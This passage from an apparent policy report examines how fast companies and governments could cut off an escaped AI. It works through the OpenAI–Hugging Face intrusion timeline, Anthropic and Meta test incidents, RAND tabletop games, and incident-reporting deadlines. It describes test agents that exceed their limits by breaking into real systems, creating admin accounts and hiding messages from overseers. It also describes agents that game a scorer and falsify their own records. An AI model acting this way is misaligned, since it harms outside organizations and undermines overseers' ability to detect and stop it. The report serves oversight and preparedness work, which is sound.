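| OpenAI's alert to the first steps to stop the tests, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | Attribution to the test, decision and start of execution |
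| First secrets taken to Hugging Face's cut-off, 11–13 July | 2.4 days | Detection and execution at Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face's cut-off to the link with OpenAI, 13–20 July | About 7 days | Attribution |
| First steps to stop the tests to the shutdown of the last related model, 19–29 July | 10 days | Rest of execution |

The table has no row for agreement because the companies hardly needed any. Hugging Face could lock intruders out of its own machines, and OpenAI could stop its own tests. The closest thing to a joint measure came on 13 July, when Hugging Face asked the cloud company Modal to lock the agents out of a customer's machine they had been using as a base. METR dates both the request and the lockout to that day.

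At OpenAI, detection took 98% of the time between the agents' return to the internet and the first steps to stop them. If the number of agents had been doubling every day, it would have grown about 2,900-fold before the alert and by only another 17% between the alert and those first steps. Even an instant response to the alert would have prevented little of that growth.

Hugging Face's 2.4 days are harder to divide between detection and cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it noticed within hours. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, detection took most of the 2.4 days and the cut-off took a few hours. Hugging Face has since changed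 its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed the response.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That would have shortened the detection lag from eleven and a half days to at most a little over two. OpenAI made this estimate already knowing what to look for, so it may be too optimistic about agents that behave differently.

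### Warnings that did not reach the right people

The eleven and a half days start on 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet. If the count starts instead on 26 May, when they first accessed the internet without authorization, there is almost no detection lag, because an OpenAI team noticed it at about that time. Nearly 54 days then passed before OpenAI began to stop the tests in July, and no other company or government was involved during that time.

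The May activity took place during training, in different runs from the July attack, so those 54 days don't measure the response to a single continuous escape. But OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and it found that such behaviour had sometimes earned the model rewards. The May observation came 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and acting on it then might have prevented the attack.

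Staff had another chance to intervene on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security flaw in the server, fixed it and approved more testing.

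Some people at OpenAI knew that the agents were communicating, and others knew that the agents had taken over a server, but the people who decided to resume testing did not have all of this information. Hugging Face had a similar problem. noze reports that several of its security systems detected signs of the intrusion, but nobody raised the priority of those signs or connected them while the attack was under way.

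The two companies then investigated the same incident separately. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI was unaware that its own agents had attacked anyone.

OpenAI's investigators found the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, they came across Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's internal server. Perez's figure of four days for tracing the attack is counted from Hugging Face's announcement. Tracing it took about seven days from the end of the attack.

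Willing companies could probably have done this faster. Hugging Face had already locked the agents out when it began looking for the culprit, so it had less reason to hurry. If both companies had sent their evidence to a common contact on 13 July, they might have found the match that week, but OpenAI would first have had to notice a problem on its side.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial AI models, but safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker stopped the models from processing the attackers' commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says it completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

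### From the alert to the shutdown

The alert of 19 July came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may partly explain why responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time the agents got much further into OpenAI's systems. By 14:43 UTC, less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. By 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the tests, one agent solved the task OpenAI had given it.

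The responders did not yet know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face, but as in the earlier cyberattacks, they could contain the activity without knowing everything about it. They only needed to know which test it came from. By the early hours of 20 July they had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test the same day.

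Completing the shutdown took longer, ten days from the alert. By 23 July, four days after the alert, OpenAI had shut down the known work with that family of research models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. It then found another, little-used version of the family and shut it down on 29 July. By then the tests were no longer running, so the ten days are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI could have worked in an emergency. But they show that a company with full control of its own machines can still overlook a running version of a model.

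Stopping the agents that carried out the attack would not have been enough either. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for OpenAI's internal server. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found the key in files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control. Some of an AI's gains can therefore outlast its shutdown, even if it hasn't copied its weights, if another AI picks up what it leaves.

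Hugging Face's cut-off may look more effective than it was. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, a day and a half before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Those that stopped early included all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped, but thinks that some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face might have had more trouble locking the agents out if these had kept running.

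### What the agents were trying to achieve

METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked and had little need for the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI did not check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

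The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help the group. Some also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents did this to deceive the scorer rather than people, but an AI that could falsify records well would slow attribution, because investigators rely on them.

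The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The agents' aims and the main dates of the attack have some independent support, but the investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so its timing rests on the company's own account.

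### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

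| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest incident | April | |
| Anthropic starts its review and stops all such tests | 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| It has identified all three incidents | 24 July | 1 day |
| It notifies Irregular and the three organizations | 27 July | 3 days, over a weekend |
| It discloses the incidents publicly | 30 July | 3 days |

The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to 16 weeks because nobody had looked for them properly. Once Anthropic did, it found them in a day. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. This is a worse sign for detection than the Hugging Face attack, which the victim found within days.

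One incident also shows how much an automatic defence can help. A model uploaded malware to a public library of programs, and the library's security system removed it after about an hour. But by then the malware had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model later used.

The models responded differently when they found evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 was allowed internet access but still took unauthorized actions.

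Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after the incidents. It didn't need another company's approval, and such a pause does far less damage than cutting off a service that customers rely on.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (The News, 2026) reported that one of Meta's models had broken into another company's systems after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. The next day, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Meta was still investigating. The detection lag can't be calculated without the date of the break-in.

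Four outside researchers have since caught OpenAI's agents leaving one another messages on public wikis, which was also unauthorized. Willison (2026) described the discovery in September.

### How far the case resembles a cut-off

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last one we get. The attack is a strong warning about how AI agents can behave, but it is weaker evidence about coordination.

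The agents were trying to score well on a test. Nobody has reported that they copied their own weights anywhere, so they depended on OpenAI's processors throughout, however many outside machines they controlled. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any moment by stopping the test. The cut-off window described earlier was therefore still open on 19 July, although delay allowed the break-in at Hugging Face.

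The outcome might have been different if the agents had wanted to escape. They had internet access for eleven and a half days before OpenAI noticed, and they also had administrator access to another company's machines. Internet access does not imply access to the weights, but if the agents had been able to reach the weights, they would have had far more time than they needed to transfer them.

Detection was the longest stage at OpenAI, and it depended on who was reading which records. Involving governments or rival companies would not necessarily have slowed it. Outsiders might even have helped, since Hugging Face noticed the attack about a week before OpenAI did.

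Fast attribution would be much harder to repeat. It took a day after OpenAI's alert because both companies were willing to compare stolen credentials and the names of internal servers. A company might hesitate to give such details to a competitor, or to anyone who might sue it. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but he might have been slower to accept that explanation from a Chinese company. If governments had suspected one another, attribution could have taken months, as it did for earlier cyberattacks.

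If the agents had been running at three companies in different countries, agreement would probably have lengthened the most, since it took almost no time here. Each company would have had to decide whether to stop its own tests or services because of somebody else's evidence. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that their own evidence did not justify stopping a single test. OpenAI has since adopted its 30-minute rule for alarms, but the rule applies only to OpenAI.

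Execution would also take longer if several companies had to search for copies of the model, since OpenAI needed ten days to find the last version on its own machines. On 16 July, Hugging Face still thought that its attacker might be an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If it had been, there might not have been a developer able to stop it, and identifying the model would not have revealed where it was running.

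## Emergency exercises and the response times in current laws and company plans

OpenAI and Hugging Face could stop the agents of July 2026 without any government's consent. No group of governments has yet had to agree on cutting off an escaped AI, so the closest thing to a rehearsal is a game in which officials and experts play the decision-makers. Players in the best-documented games found they lacked the information, contacts and plans to act quickly. Laws in Europe and the United States now set deadlines for reporting an AI incident, but not for stopping the AI. OpenAI has set itself a deadline for stopping it.

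### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game called Robot Insurgency, which RAND, an American research organization, ran four times over two months from the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They had two hours to complete two turns.

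In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible, and the responses they wanted depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that had just mobilized against China would find it hard to ask for its help the same week.

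After real cyberattacks, companies could block a worm or disconnect software long before anyone knew who was responsible. The players also found measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of military networks. The United States could take these measures at home, but the need to identify the attacker delayed the steps that required another government. A cut-off across several countries would consist largely of such steps.

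The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They now wanted to shut down the infected machines, but they did not know which ones were most dangerous or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would have needed network owners to tell them what was happening and the makers of imported robots to help switch the robots off. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would use to organize the response.

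In all four runs, players wished the United States already had a back channel to China for such an emergency. They expected diplomatic arrangements to be hard to set up in the time available.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The last run was the only one with no analysts. Nobody played China, a cloud company or a robot manufacturer, so the game could show whom the Americans would want to call but not how long those parties would take to agree.

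*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. These exercises have the same gap, because each group only had to reach decisions within one government.

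### A shutdown that came too late

In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in his newsletter, The Real AI, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a game he played in Washington, based on the scenario *AI 2027*. The players included well-known writers on AI and former officials. After the AI disobeyed in a way nobody could miss, the players had every server in all countries unplugged, which took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost.

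The detection lag L was close to zero, but the coordination delay C was a few months, which was longer than the window W. In that situation, governments act too late to stop an AI. Krueger does not explain what took the players so long, so those months may include doubt and bargaining as well as the time that willing governments would need.

In a discussion at the end, the players judged that the AI would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone, but they did not act this out. Their judgement assumes that the AI could run on a few computers and would be clever enough to rebuild its power from there. The first assumption is doubtful for today's largest models, which need dozens of advanced processors. A copy on a few ordinary computers would have to be much smaller or much more efficient.

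Krueger thinks the shutdown also hurt the players, because it removed every other AI that might have competed with the escaped one. A shutdown that covers everything is simpler to order than one aimed at a single model, but it takes away tools people might use to find the copies it misses.

### How much the designers decide

In any such game, somebody has to decide how fast the AI spreads, and that decision largely determines the result. RAND's players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues, who wrote the scenario to emphasize loss of control, attribute this view to how far the AI had already spread. If the second turn had opened a day after the attack, with copies at three known data centres, the same players might well have been confident that they could respond effectively.

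The designers also set how quickly the humans can respond. RAND's players learned who was responsible after a week because the designers had scheduled the reveal for then. Real investigators took a month to link the WannaCry worm to North Korea with moderate confidence. The length of a turn also limits response times. If each turn stands for three months, a shutdown takes at least three months, even if the players agree on it within a minute.

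Neither the week in RAND's game nor the few months in Washington measures how fast governments can act. The players' requests are better evidence, because nobody scripted their wish for a line of communication with China. Some caution is still needed, because RAND designed the game to find gaps and its note-takers were listening for missing capabilities and plans, so they were likely to find some.

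RAND intends to repeat the game with changes, such as giving players the means to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing the versions could be more informative than any single result. Suppose players contained the AI in six of ten runs when they identified the attacker within a day, and in one of ten when it took them a week. Neither figure would be a forecast, but the difference would suggest how much fast attribution helps.

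### What one country could do alone

If joint action is too slow, a powerful country might try to stop the AI by itself. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND game, examined this possibility in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take quickly, without lengthy coordination with other countries. He found three worth studying but thought none would work reliably.

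The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The walls of large data centres would probably shield much of the equipment inside, and nobody can know how much would survive without trying it. Other nuclear powers would also mistake the explosions for a first strike unless the United States had already convinced them otherwise. Vermeer selected this option because it avoids coordination, but it would require very delicate coordination with those powers.

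Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread, but the network has so many alternative routes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would disrupt services people need to survive. The third option is to release a specialized AI to hunt the escaped one. Vermeer considers this speculative, partly because people might lose control of it too.

Vermeer's findings apply to a late and extreme stage. He assumes an AI that has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world and might be able to function without human maintainers, which would put it beyond the dependence period. He also leaves out more local steps, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. His paper therefore doesn't imply that a cut-off would fail in the first days after an escape, but it gives reason to doubt that a single government could make up for a missed cut-off later. Vermeer concludes that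 countries should coordinate before a crisis.

### When to start

Coordination can't begin until someone decides there is an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and governments lack a common way to analyse one. The report recommends that developers write down who must tell whom and practise the procedure regularly.

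OpenAI's staff had to make such a decision on 27 June 2026, when they traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. A rule written beforehand might have stopped the test if its author had anticipated agents passing messages through a software server.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to supply such a threshold in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, such behaviour appears only in research. At level 4, it is widespread in products and several kinds occur together, with concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

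The Hugging Face attack would be hard to place on this scale. It began in a research test, which suggests level 1. But the agents also acquired resources without permission, some practised falsifying records, and they broke into a real company, all of which point towards level 4. Two governments could in good faith choose different levels based on the same facts. The scale also does not commit anyone to act at a given level, although parties could add such commitments, for instance by agreeing that cloud companies will search their customers' accounts at level 3.

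Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. If they are right, less serious incidents will give governments time to agree on such triggers before they need them. In two exercises of its own, the institute found that policymakers knew much less than AI researchers about what losing control of an AI could involve. Explaining the problem to them would therefore take up some of the time before an agreement.

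### The times that laws and companies promise

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines in days for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own deadlines for developers of leading models.

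| Rule | What has to happen | Time allowed | When the clock starts | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Report to the EU's AI Office | 2 days | Developer learns that its model was involved | In force for signatories |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Report to the AI Office | 5 days | Same | In force for signatories |
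| California, critical safety incident | Report to the state's emergency office | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Developer discovers the risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, critical safety incident | Report to the state | 72 hours | Developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
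| US–China incident channel | Not public | None published | Not public | Agreed in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's alarm rule | Pause the activity unless the alarm is false | 30 minutes | Monitoring raises an alarm | Company policy |

Every legal deadline in the table is for reporting to an authority, so a developer could meet all of them while its model kept running on other companies' machines.

In the invented case, the developer confirmed on day 14 that the escaped model was its own. Under the EU code, it would have until day 19 to report this, two days after the model reached the fifth cloud company. New York's 72-hour limit would end on day 17, the same day the model reached that company. Officials would only start to consider what to do after they received the report. In the five days the EU code allows, a model copying itself at the pace of Palisade's test model could make 133 copies,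 one after another.

The deadline would have made no difference to the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack on 20 July, a week after it had ended, and the code's five-day deadline would have given the company until 25 July.

A quiet escape might not count as an incident under California law. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model, or the theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that copied itself to rented machines and sold a bookkeeping service would have injured nobody, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether the deception provision applied. New York's law follows California's closely. The EU code is better suited to this danger because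 it expressly counts a model copying out its own weights as a cybersecurity breach.

Reports can still shorten a later response if they reach someone who can use them. An authority that hears from two companies in the same week might notice that they are dealing with the same AI, which OpenAI and Hugging Face failed to notice for days. But California's emergency office is allowed to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and has no duty to warn the cloud companies that might be hosting copies of the AI.

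### Power to act without a deadline

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This helps while the developer controls the model, but the request does not go to a cloud company that is unknowingly running a copy.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, but that it reserves the right to step in if a company proceeds despite safety concerns (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that such an intervention can take less than a day, though no rule required that speed. Without a deadline, a government may act at once or spend a month studying the evidence, and other countries cannot plan on either.

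### A channel to China, on paper

The United States and China have agreed to something like the back channel that RAND's players wanted. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two presidents agreed to it when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Each government's announcement described a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

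The agreement was announced before its details were settled. On 3 October, about a week after the announcement, Bessent was still planning to propose a procedure for the two sides to notify each other when something goes wrong, and said he thought Beijing would accept it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for a warning, or how either side should respond to one. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump announced they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

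Some preparation may be happening in private, and even a telephone line alone would help. In the hypothetical case, it might save a day of searching for the right official in another country, though that official might still not believe the caller. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. RAND's players faced the same confusion in their first turn, when they could not tell whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner.

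China has reasons to take part willingly. Bessent told Axios that his talks with the Chinese vice premier covered uncontrolled AI agents. He also said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that the incident had helped convince Beijing of how powerful the technology is. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, given while he was promoting his own proposal.

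### The rule that requires a pause

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that the alarms come from an AI monitor that reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work.

The rule makes stopping the default, as do the proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence. If people hesitate, the result is a pause. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause at 12:33 UTC, about five hours before responders began stopping the tests.

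Half an hour is also less than the 54 minutes that Palisade's model took per copy. But the half-hour starts with the alarm, and the monitor might raise it late or not at all. The rule would not necessarily have helped on 27 June, when staff understood the alert and judged it harmless. It would have let them continue if they regarded such an alert as a false alarm.

False alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose the monitor raises 40 false alarms a week and staff can clear 95% of them in time. They would then have to pause legitimate work twice a week. If each pause held up an expensive experiment, managers might be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. The company would then respond faster to alarms but take longer to detect real problems.

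Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors catch sabotage than into automatic shutdown. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Businesses that use other companies' agents can buy an off switch, such as the one Salesforce sells, which lets an operator halt a single agent or a whole company account and blocks the login details an agent needs for its work.

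All these measures work only on systems the company or its customer controls, so they would not stop a copy that had reached a cloud company in Japan.

### Stages that no deadline covers

The legal deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved, so they don't limit how long detection can take. OpenAI and Anthropic took days or weeks to notice break-ins by their models, and neither would have missed a reporting deadline during that time.

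The rules cover attribution only in part. NIS2 requires cloud companies to report their own incidents quickly, but neither it nor the AI laws set a deadline for them to search their machines when another company has lost a model. Agreement has no time limit, because none of the rules in the table requires two governments, or even two companies, to answer each other's shutdown requests by a certain time. A joint deadline would be harder to enforce than a reporting deadline, since a government can truthfully reply within an hour that it needs more evidence. The parties could instead copy OpenAI's approach and agree that each will suspend the suspicious accounts unless it objects in time.

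The only deadline for carrying out a cut-off is an internal one at OpenAI, and it covers the first pause rather than the complete removal of a model. After the July attack, Krueger argued in online comments that OpenAI should have to show with very high confidence that its agents had not copied out their weights. None of the deadlines in the table requires such proof. Without it, the parties to a cut-off could switch off every copy they know of and still have no agreed way to decide when to stop looking for more.
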